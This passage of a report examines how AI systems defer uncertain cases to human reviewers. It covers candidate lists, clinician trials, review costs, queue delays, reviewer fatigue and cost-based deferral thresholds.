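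The second figure probably comes from fewer than 20 trials, because that version was set to omit the right answer only 5% of the time. The images on which the AI failed may also have been harder for people. But the researchers assigned participants to versions at random, and participants whose version could omit the right answer more often also abandoned more right answers. This suggests that the lists were at least partly responsible.

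The lists also helped people reach the right answer. With another version, people who started without the right number ended with it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's list included it, compared with 6.4% when it did not.

### Adding the reviewer's own candidates

If reviewers write down their own candidates before seeing the model's, the system can use both. The method in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) starts with the person's list, removes candidates to which the model assigns a very low probability, and adds likely ones that the person missed. It uses two probability cut-offs, normally a low one for keeping the person's candidates and a higher one for adding new ones.

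Suppose a doctor looking at the doubtful rash proposes psoriasis and ringworm. The model gives eczema 0.48, psoriasis 0.31 and ringworm 0.14. If the cut-offs are 0.10 for keeping a candidate the doctor proposed and 0.40 for adding a new one, the final list has all three, but psoriasis and ringworm are on it only because the doctor proposed them.

To set the cut-offs, the designer splits past cases by whether the person's list contained the right answer. The designer uses the cases where it did to set the cut-off for keeping candidates, making it low enough to lose at most, say, 5% of the right answers people had listed. The other cases are used to set the cut-off for adding candidates, so that the system recovers a chosen share of the right answers people had missed. Noorani and colleagues prove that, if the model's probabilities are correct, two cut-offs of this kind give the shortest average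 list that meets both targets.

The table gives the share of lists containing the right answer, with the average number of candidates in brackets. The researchers set the model's own lists to contain the right answer about as often as the joint lists do.

| Task | Person's list | Model's list | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy images | 80% (2.0) | 91% (1.7) | 90% (1.5) |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87% (2.0) | 93% (2.0) | 93% (1.7) |
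| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87% (2.0) | 90% (9.1) | 93% (3.1) |

On the noisy images, joint lists lacked the right answer half as often as the person's lists and were also shorter. If the system dropped the permitted 5% of the right answers people had listed, it lost about 4 answers in every 100 cases and recovered about 14 of the 20 that people had missed. The person's candidates helped the weaker language model most, which needed nine candidates per list without them.

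These gains may not carry over to individual reviewers. For images, each "person's" list was the two labels that several people had chosen most often, and a group's combined list is probably better than one person's. The lists for diagnosis came from a rule-based program that generated artificial patient records. Nobody chose a final answer from a joint list, so the results show a lower rate of missing answers but don't measure how often people would choose the wrong candidate. "Harm" here means only removing a right candidate from the list, whether or not the person would have chosen it.

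Reviewers may also change what they propose once they know the system will edit it. Noorani and colleagues have a second version of their method that adjusts the cut-offs after each case, but it needs the right answer each time, and many services get that answer late or never.

### Should the list include "none of these"?

A simpler remedy is to let reviewers reject the whole list. This falls between the strict interface and the lenient one, which did worse in the earlier comparison. When the right answer is missing, choosing "None of these" marks the case for follow-up, though it doesn't supply the answer. A strict interface would record a wrong answer instead.

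Whether the option lowers the remaining risk depends on how often reviewers reject lists with and without the right answer, and on how accurate the follow-up is. Naser and colleagues' participants rejected 64% of the lists without the target and 22% of those with it. Suppose reviewers of rashes did the same and 20% of their lists lacked the right answer. In every 100 deferred cases, they would reject about 13 lists without the right answer and 18 with it.

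The follow-up would then handle 30 cases, most of which had the right answer on the list. If the follow-up were right with probability *q*, it would fix 12.8*q* of the bad lists and lose up to 17.6(1 − *q*) of the good ones. The option therefore lowers the error rate if *q* is above about 58%. The break-even point is probably lower, because some people who wrongly reject a good list would have picked the wrong candidate from it anyway.

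If only 5% of lists lacked the answer, *q* would have to be about 87%. A strict interface is then reasonable unless a specialist or a further test can settle the rejected cases reliably. Forcing a choice would make no sense in passport screening, where almost every list lacks a match, because officers would have to accuse an innocent person in 399 of every 400 searches.

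## Do clinicians do better with a list, one suggestion or none?

Most of the reviewers in the last two sections were students or people recruited online. Clinicians have more training and may use a model's output differently. Several trials have tested clinicians with lists, single suggestions and withheld predictions, but none of the trials described here gave them lists only for deferred cases.

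### Withholding the wrong predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested 259 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are COPD (a chronic lung disease), heart failure and pneumonia. A patient can have any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients, with a medical history, test results and a chest X-ray, and decided separately about each condition.

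All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see a version that withheld some of them. The second group saw a message that the model was deferring to the clinician in place of each withheld prediction. The researchers used the answer key to choose what to withhold, so they could study people's reactions separately from the quality of the confidence scores. They withheld 28 of the 135 possible predictions, and the model was right on about 10% of those 28.

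The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 predictions.

| | No AI (first three cases) | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

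Only the last two columns compare randomly assigned groups. Clinicians gave far fewer unneeded treatments when the system withheld its wrong predictions, but they missed just as many needed treatments.

The researchers also conclude that withholding predictions makes clinicians miss more treatments than they would without AI. The evidence for this is weaker because the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. The increase was statistically significant for missed treatments but not for missed diagnoses. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance, returned almost to its starting level.

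Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was only 2 points higher. People may learn from experience what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not run significance tests on these subgroups.

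### What a deferral tells the reviewer

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people handle a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved. The researchers suggest two reasons why clinicians might not. They may take a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition is absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this. They may also focus on the conditions that still have a visible prediction. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely and shows no prediction for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily.

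When a system defers based on its confidence, a withheld prediction can carry information about the patient. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia. The model calls it likely in 20 patients, 18 of whom have it, and unlikely in 55, 3 of whom have it. It defers on the other 25, 9 of whom have it. The rate among deferred patients is 36%, above the overall 30%, so a clinician who takes a deferral as a "no" would lower their estimate when they should raise it. With different thresholds, the rate could be below 30%, so clinicians can't know how to interpret a deferral unless someone tells them how often deferred patients have the condition.

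Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, separated the effect of telling people that an AI had deferred from the effect of showing them its prediction. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80, but participants did not know that it had deferred on every one. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

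People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the deferral notice. Adding the prediction to the notice lowered accuracy to about 59%. The researchers think the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure effort.

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than right ones raised it. Without a notice, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues explain that people who hadn't seen the predictions already agreed with about 70% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, so wrong predictions more often differed from people's own answers and could change them. People also followed the AI more when they were unsure, as reviewers of deferred cases often will be.

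The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, which made its predictions useless overall. They do not expect the same results in other settings, and the study provides little evidence about how accurate clinicians would be. But it shows that a deferral notice can change people's answers even when the case and the other information stay the same.

The deferral notice helped participants in the wildlife study, while clinicians in the respiratory study seemed to do slightly worse when predictions were withheld than they did without AI. One possible reason is that participants had only one question to answer about each wildlife photograph, so a deferral left no other predictions on the screen to distract them. The respiratory study also compared cases with withheld predictions to earlier cases without AI, while everyone in the wildlife study knew they were working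 with an AI.

The size of this effect could decide whether a list is worth showing. In the first section's example, a reviewer with no list was wrong on 30% of deferred cases, and the remaining risk was 12.5%. If a deferral notice raised that error rate by 7 percentage points, as it may have done for treatment decisions in the respiratory study, the remaining risk would be 14.6%. The strict list, at 13.1%, would then be the better choice. The 7-point difference was not statistically significant, so it justifies measuring reviewers' accuracy with the notice in place, but not preferring lists.

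### Ranked probabilities for skin cancer

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared several ways of showing a model's output. Their 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They assigned each image one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

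- the model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the model's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Seeing the model's probabilities for the seven diagnoses raised people's accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, about the same as the model's own average of 77.7% across those diagnoses. The malignancy score and the similar images did not improve accuracy. The researchers randomised which kind of help people received for each image, but the 13-point gain comes from comparing people's first and second answers to the same image.

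The list's advantage over the malignancy score is weak evidence that lists beat single suggestions. The score could help someone decide whether to take a biopsy, but it did not name any of the seven diagnoses. A fairer test would have compared the list with the model's top diagnosis alone.

Participants seem to have used the probabilities much like a single suggestion. When they changed their answer, they almost always switched to the model's top diagnosis. When they kept an answer that differed from it, theirs was usually the model's second or third choice. The lower-ranked diagnoses apparently gave people some support for resisting the top suggestion, which would be useful in deferred cases, but people rarely used them to find a diagnosis they had not thought of.

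In a second experiment with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5 points with the normal output and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered output. Every experience group was vulnerable, including people with more than ten years of practice. In the first experiment, those experts had benefited from the probabilities only when they were unsure of their own answer.

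*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) cites a later meta-analysis of 12 studies in which clinicians with AI support detected a larger share of skin cancers and correctly cleared a larger share of harmless lesions. Clinicians who were not dermatologists improved most. Average performance can rise even if clinicians do worse on the cases that the AI gets wrong, and a deferral system sends reviewers many of those cases.

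### Trials of diagnosis lists

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 22 physicians to read 16 case histories with or without a list of an AI system's ten most likely diagnoses. The physicians could write down up to three diagnoses for each case, and an answer counted as right if any of them was correct. By design, half of the lists contained the right diagnosis.

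Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57.4% with lists and 56.3% without. When the list included the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were correct 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who didn't. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it did worse, at 30.7% compared with 38.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 11 physicians in each group, but both fit the pattern in the other experiments.

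If the two differences are real, the value of a list depends on how often it lacks the right answer. The physicians' accuracy rose by 11.4 points when the list included the answer and fell by 7.9 when it didn't, so lists would help on average unless more than about 59% of them lacked the answer. In the worked example, where 20% of lists lacked it, accuracy would rise by about 7.5 points.

Physicians with lists left out a correct diagnosis that was on the list 15.9% of the time, close to the 15% selection error rate in the worked example. The rate would probably be higher if they had been allowed only one answer. In 14.8% of all their cases, they wrote down only wrong diagnoses from the AI's list. Interns did this in 25.0% of cases and fully trained physicians in 9.4%.

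A more recent trial compared a list, one suggestion and no help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI help. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses, so those shown a list could give an answer that wasn't on it.

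Compared with no help, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a single diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with a list and 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning. Only the last gain was statistically significant. The difference between the list and the single diagnosis is too small to show which is better.

Radiologists given a list were much more likely to follow GPT-4 when its first answer was wrong. They gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of such cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The figures were 25% to 31% for radiologists given a single diagnosis and 30% for those given step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses outside it. But that can't fully account for the errors, because in three of the seven cases where the list's first answer was wrong, the right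 diagnosis was further down.

GPT-4's answers may also explain part of the difference. Its first answer was right in 65% of cases when it produced a list, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 80% when it reasoned step by step. The groups therefore saw wrong answers on different cases, and some of those answers may have been more tempting than others. On cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 95.8% with lists, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without help. This suggests that the list format may be less of a problem than the quality of the list's first answer. However, step-by-step reasoning still did best in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct.

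### Other trials of AI advice

In some trials, clinicians could use a language model freely instead of receiving a fixed output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. Their median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so access to the model was not enough for physicians to match its score.

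People who know less can gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 68 students, who put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of answers with a language model's help and in 32.4% without it. Specialists are unlikely to gain as much.

*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) tested eye doctors before and after they read a response from AMIE, a medical language model from Google. Fellows, doctors in specialist training, named the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases before and 86% after. Residents, who are at an earlier stage of training, went from 90% to 89%. AMIE's own first choice was right 83% of the time, so the residents had little to gain from it.

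The effect on missed disease was larger in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026). Clinicians assessed patients for diseases of the voice box, first alone and then with a card showing an AI model's provisional category. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% with the card, while the model alone was right for 71.4% of the patients. The clinicians corrected 99 of their 402 wrong answers and changed 43 of their 398 right answers to wrong ones.

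With the card, readers recognised 75.0% of precancerous or malignant lesions, up from 53.9%. They correctly cleared 88.1% of the other cases, down from 90.6%. A single suggestion can greatly reduce missed disease if the model is much better than the reviewer. But neither this study nor the one on eye disease had a control group that took a second look without AI, so the second look alone could explain some of the changes.

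### Comparing the three ways to defer

The table separates the randomised comparisons from those that used the same clinicians before and after they saw AI output.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions withheld or shown, respiratory failure | 55% withheld, 50% shown | Yes |
| Wrong predictions withheld or no AI, respiratory failure | 55% withheld, 62% no AI | No |
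| List of ten or no list, Harada and colleagues | 57.4% with list, 56.3% without | Yes |
| List of five or no help, Spitzer and colleagues | 2.5 points higher with list | Yes |
| One diagnosis or no help, Spitzer and colleagues | 5.0 points higher with diagnosis | Yes |
| Seven ranked probabilities or no help, Tschandl and colleagues | 77.0% with probabilities, 63.6% without | No |

No format clearly makes clinicians most accurate. Only one trial in this report randomised clinicians to a list, a single diagnosis or no help, and it found no reliable difference between the three. In the two groups that had help, the trial showed AI output for every case. It did not test a deferral notice, so its results for clinicians without help may not apply to clinicians who know the AI has withheld its answer.

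Evidence on missed diagnoses comes mostly from separate studies. The card for laryngeal disease reduced misses, while wrong predictions in the respiratory study seemed to increase them. In Harada and colleagues' trial, physicians with lists missed fewer diagnoses when the list included the correct diagnosis and more when it did not. The sizes of these effects are not comparable because the diseases, models and definitions of a miss differ.

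Wrong advice misled clinicians both when it stood alone and when it came first on a list. Withholding suggestions avoids this harm but also loses some right ones. The respiratory study is little help in measuring that loss, because about nine in ten of the predictions it withheld were wrong, and a confidence threshold would withhold a more even mix of right and wrong predictions. In the study, seeing predictions that were right 91% of the time raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%, while seeing those that were right 10% of the time lowered it from 62% to 50%. As a rough estimate, if the effect changes steadily between these two points, showing a suggestion helps only when the model is right more than about 67% of the time.

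In the worked example, the model's top answer was right in only 45% of deferred cases. By the same estimate, showing that answer would lower treatment accuracy by about 5 points compared with using no AI, while withholding a prediction would lower it by about 7. For diagnosis, the losses would be about 3 points with the answer shown and 1 point with it withheld. These differences are too uncertain to choose between the two options, but the estimates suggest that both would make clinicians less accurate on such cases.

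## What does review cost in time, attention and capacity?

The clinician trials mostly measured how often people were right, but a service also has to pay for reviewers' time. Averaged over all cases, automated and reviewed, the time spent on review is

review time per case = *d*(*f* + *gL*)

where *d* is the deferral rate, *f* is the time a reviewer needs to open and understand a case, *g* is the extra time for each candidate and *L* is the length of the list.

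### The price of one more candidate

Suppose each candidate takes 2 seconds to consider. If a reviewer needs a minute to read a patient's history and study the photograph, reviewing two candidates takes 64 seconds and reviewing three takes 66, or 3% more. If the case is a simple snapshot that takes 5 seconds to understand, the third candidate raises the review time from 9 seconds to 11, or 22%.

Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how often the added candidate is right. At a deferral rate of 30%, a service with 1,000 cases reviews 300, so adding one more candidate to every list adds ten minutes of review in total. If that candidate is right 14% of the time, as ringworm is for the doubtful rash, 42 more lists contain the answer. A tenth candidate that is right 0.5% of the time also adds ten minutes, but only one or two more lists contain the answer.

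Some candidates take much longer to check. A fingerprint examiner has to compare each print with the mark, and a doctor may need to look up a rare condition. At a minute per candidate, those 42 answers would take five hours of reviewers' time.

### Does a list save time?

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) measured how time varied with the number of suggestions shown, though for writing rather than review. In the study, 156 people each wrote four emails, with a different number of suggested phrases on screen each time.

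| Suggestions shown | Time to pick one | Time for the whole email |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 196 s |
| One | 2.4 s | 188 s |
| Three | 4.0 s | 209 s |
| Six | 5.5 s | 247 s |

When people wrote emails with suggested text, each extra suggestion added about 0.6 seconds to the time they took to pick one. They accepted a suggestion from only about 15% of the lists, so a list could also slow them down without contributing any text. Emails took significantly longer to write with six suggestions than with none, and the 8 seconds saved with one suggestion could be due to chance. Unlike an email writer, a reviewer has to settle every case and can't ignore the list, so the picking times are probably more relevant to review than the total writing times.

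*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) also found no significant time saving when people could ask for suggested sentences. The researchers suggest that choosing between suggestions, and reading poor ones, used up the time saved on typing.

Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes to label 16 images, and those who saw ten answers or a conformal list were slightly slower than those who saw one answer or none. Lists saved significant time on only one of Cresswell and colleagues' three tasks. A review with a list will therefore probably take about as long as one without, so lists are worth using only if they improve accuracy.

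Staffing plans also need to account for the mean review time, which can be much longer than the median. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 36 seconds per case but a mean of 69 seconds, based on mammograms from more than a million women. A deferral system would probably send reviewers a larger share of slow cases.

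### Cost per error avoided

The earlier count of answer pairs reviewed per error avoided on SQuAD can be extended to any system. For a group of deferred cases,

reviews per error avoided = 1 / (model's error rate − error rate after review)

The table applies this to the worked example from the first section, assuming a perfect reviewer and a strict interface. At the initial threshold, 30% of cases go to review. Raising the threshold increases this to 50%.

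| Cases sent to review | Model wrong | Wrong after review | Reviews per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 55% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Next 20% | 10% | 4% | 16.7 |
| All 50% | 37% | 13.6% | 4.3 |

At 64 seconds per review, avoiding an error takes about 3 minutes in the first group and 18 minutes in the second. The second group takes longer because the higher threshold adds cases that the model mostly gets right, so most reviews only confirm its answer. The average of 4.3 reviews doesn't show this increase, so an operator deciding whether to raise the threshold should look at the review time per avoided error for the newly deferred cases alone.

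If the reviewer chooses wrongly in 15% of the cases where the answer is listed, the first group needs 4.3 reviews for each error avoided. In the second group, the extra reviews would cause more errors than they prevented, as the first section showed.

### How much review does a target need?

Chatrath and colleagues built a test called READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, to measure how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a given accuracy. It uses the agent's stated confidence to decide which of the clinical audits go to a person, and works as follows:

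1. Run the agent on all 750 cases and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. On half of the cases, find the threshold that needs the least review while keeping the estimated accuracy of the whole system at least 5 points above the target.
3. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases.
4. Pass the system only if a 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy reaches the target.

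The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the deferral rate times the cost of a review. Chatrath and colleagues used the same cost for every review, so the threshold that defers the fewest cases is the cheapest. The results again assume reviewers are right 90% of the time.

With a target of 76%, two agents that were almost equally accurate alone needed quite different amounts of review:

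| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Ranking score (AUROC) | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so its deferred cases contained more of the mistakes a reviewer could fix.

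A reviewer would avoid more errors per review on the cases each agent was less confident about. Sonnet 5 was right on 83.7% of the more confident half of its cases, which implies about 61% on the other half. GPT-5.4 was right on 79.2% of its more confident half, which implies about 66% on the other. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would need about 3.5 reviews to avoid one error on Sonnet 5's less confident half and about 16 on its more confident half. For GPT-5.4, the figures are about 4.2 and 9.

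If a review took ten minutes, 1,000 audits would need about 49 hours of review with Sonnet 5 and 65 with GPT-5.4. But comparing two agents at a single accuracy target can mislead, because an agent that gives only a few different confidence levels allows only a few thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave an estimated accuracy of 87.4%, far above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and every case had to go to review. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

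The lower bound in the last step also matters. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% accuracy with only 10.9% review, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. With a larger safety margin, it would have passed but needed 32.0% review. By a target of 85%, every agent needed more than 90% review. That is a lot of review for 9 more points of accuracy, and the amount depends on the assumption that reviewers succeed 90% of the time.

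### When deferred cases have to wait

The cost model so far assumes that a reviewer is always available. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. If each reviewer checked 10,000 posts a month, Facebook could review at most 0.25% of posts, even if the threshold that minimises errors would send more to review.

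Queues can become long even before reviewers reach their limit. Suppose one case arrives every minute and a team has a 35% chance of finishing a review in any minute. If the system defers cases at random at a rate *d*, and *μ* is the team's capacity of 0.35 reviews per minute, then

average backlog = *d*(1 − *μ*) / (*μ* − *d*)

At a deferral rate of 20%, the average backlog is 0.9 cases and the average wait is about 4 minutes. At 30%, these rise to 3.9 cases and 13 minutes. At 33%, they reach 10.7 cases and more than half an hour. At 40%, the backlog grows by about five cases for every 100 arrivals and never clears.

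List length therefore matters more for a busy team. If the system defers 30% of cases and a third candidate lengthens each review by 3%, as in the first example, the average backlog rises from 3.9 cases to 5.0. The 22% increase in the second example would cut capacity to about 29 reviews per 100 minutes, so the queue would grow without limit.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out when a case is worth adding to a queue for expert review. In the paper's experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. In each round, one case arrives and the experts finish a review with probability 0.35. The best rule is to defer a case only if the expected penalty for accepting the model's answer exceeds the combined penalties for the review and the delay it causes.

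The table applies their formula to the last case of a session, when no later case could be held up.

| Cases already waiting | Cost of delay | Total cost of deferring | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 9% |

If its confidence of 0.48 is accurate, the system would send the doubtful rash to a person when the queue is empty but accept eczema as the answer when three cases are waiting. Saketos and colleagues prove that the cut-off never exceeds 69%, its value for an empty queue at the end of a session. Earlier in the session, a deferred case may also delay later ones. A fixed cut-off does not adjust for the queue or the time left in the session, so it defers too much when the team is busy or too little when it is idle.

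An application with little tolerance for errors may not be able to accept a doubtful answer just because reviewers are busy. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 10 instead of 1, the confidence cut-off with seven cases waiting would be about 91% instead of 9%. The queue would then fill quickly, and the service would need more reviewers or a way to put urgent cases first.

Lykouris and Weng apply a similar rule to content moderation, where a harmful post can keep doing damage while it waits for review. Their method sends a post to review if the expected harm from relying on the model over the post's lifetime outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did much better than methods that ignored congestion. A post that is probably harmless but could be very harmful may deserve review more than one that is almost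 certainly close to neutral, even though the second is closer to the borderline.

Both papers also address a gap in the feedback. The system learns whether the model was right only when a person reviews the case, so if it wrongly accepts a group of answers without review, the mistake may never be discovered. Saketos and colleagues' method assumes the worst plausible accuracy for each confidence level until people have reviewed enough cases. This requires more reviews at first but protects against misleading confidence scores. On medical exam questions, where the scores were nearly uninformative, a rule that treated them as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method.

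If a system defers by list length, an operator can also reduce the workload by lowering the target for list coverage. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) points out that, with the simple conformal score described earlier, lowering the target too far raises the workload again, because the method produces more empty lists, which also go to a person.

Saketos and colleagues and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always find the right answer, however long they have been working.

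### Do reviewers get worse as they tire?

Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less accurate as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine people in an image-labelling dataset became less accurate by more than 10 points between the two halves of their session. That is weak evidence of a general problem, because the dataset includes more than 2,500 people and some large drops would occur by chance.

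Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such decline in real screening. They followed 360 experts for up to 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes, and the share of cancers the experts detected did not change. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because of fewer false alarms. The experts also sped up, from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds per case. For part of the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain it.

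The clinical study is the better guide to routine screening because it is much larger and measured real work. But the experts chose when to take breaks, and screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women. A deferral queue contains more difficult cases, and an operator may not let reviewers set their own pace. A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss found that detected cancers fell slightly over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell more.

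Given this disagreement, it would be risky to build one pattern of fatigue into a deferral rule, because real reviewers may not follow it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* does this in simulation, using a simulated reviewer whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls as deferred cases accumulate. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The method reserves the simulated reviewer for the cases where they are most useful.

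Mou and colleagues base the decision to defer a case on the reviewer's recent results. Their system can send fewer cases when the reviewer starts making mistakes and more when accuracy recovers after a break. It did better than standard deferral methods in tests with simulated reviewers, some of whom followed the accuracy patterns of real people. But someone has to check the reviewer's answers soon enough for the results to be useful, which adds to the work of review.

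### Paying attention when errors are rare

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists missed some cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found the same ones when 50% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in baggage screeners and drivers, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

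Adding reviewers does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three independent reviewers each have a 48.9% chance of being right, a majority vote is right only 48.4% of the time, so a service would pay for three reviews and get a slightly less reliable answer than one reviewer would give.

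Deferral should make this problem less severe, because it concentrates the model's mistakes in the review queue. But as the deferral rate rises, reviewers see more cases, and a smaller proportion of them contain errors. If this makes reviewers less alert, the amount of review needed to avoid each error rises faster than the earlier table suggests.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found this kind of inattention with AI output. A mock model drew boxes around supposed targets in an image, and people checked them. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong item. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident but missed hidden defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular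 fault.

One remedy for missed rare cases is to give reviewers more practice with them. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. People missed fewer of them when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

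Reviewers could get similar practice from the solved cases suggested earlier as a test of whether they notice a missing answer, if they got feedback on them. These tests also take up capacity. If one in every 20 cases a reviewer saw were a test, the average backlog in the queue example would rise from 3.9 cases to about 6, so it would make sense to give out tests when the queue is short.

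## How should the threshold be set for tolerant and intolerant applications?

A service should send a case to a person when the harm that review is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of the review. In 1970, Chow worked out a rule for this decision when a system incurs a fixed penalty for each case it declines. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule as declining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty.

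### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs *E*, a review costs *c*, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Accepting the model's answer costs *E*(1 − *p*) on average, while a review costs *c*. The system should therefore defer the case if

*E*(1 − *p*) > *c*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*E*

The right-hand side is the operating threshold. If a review costs 0.40 and an error costs 1, the threshold is 0.60, so the system sends the doubtful rash, with a confidence of 0.48, to a person but not the clear one, with a confidence of 0.93. If an error costs 10, the threshold rises to 0.96 and both cases go to a person. If an error costs less than a review, the threshold falls below zero and the system should never defer.

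When some errors are worse than others, the system has to multiply the loss from each possible error by its probability and add the results. Suppose a model gives a mole a 97% chance of being harmless and a 3% chance of being melanoma. If a missed melanoma counts as a loss of 100, calling the mole harmless has an expected loss of 3. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as a loss of 1, calling it melanoma has an expected loss of 0.97. Both are above the threshold of 0.40, so the mole should go to a person even though the model is 97% sure it is harmless.

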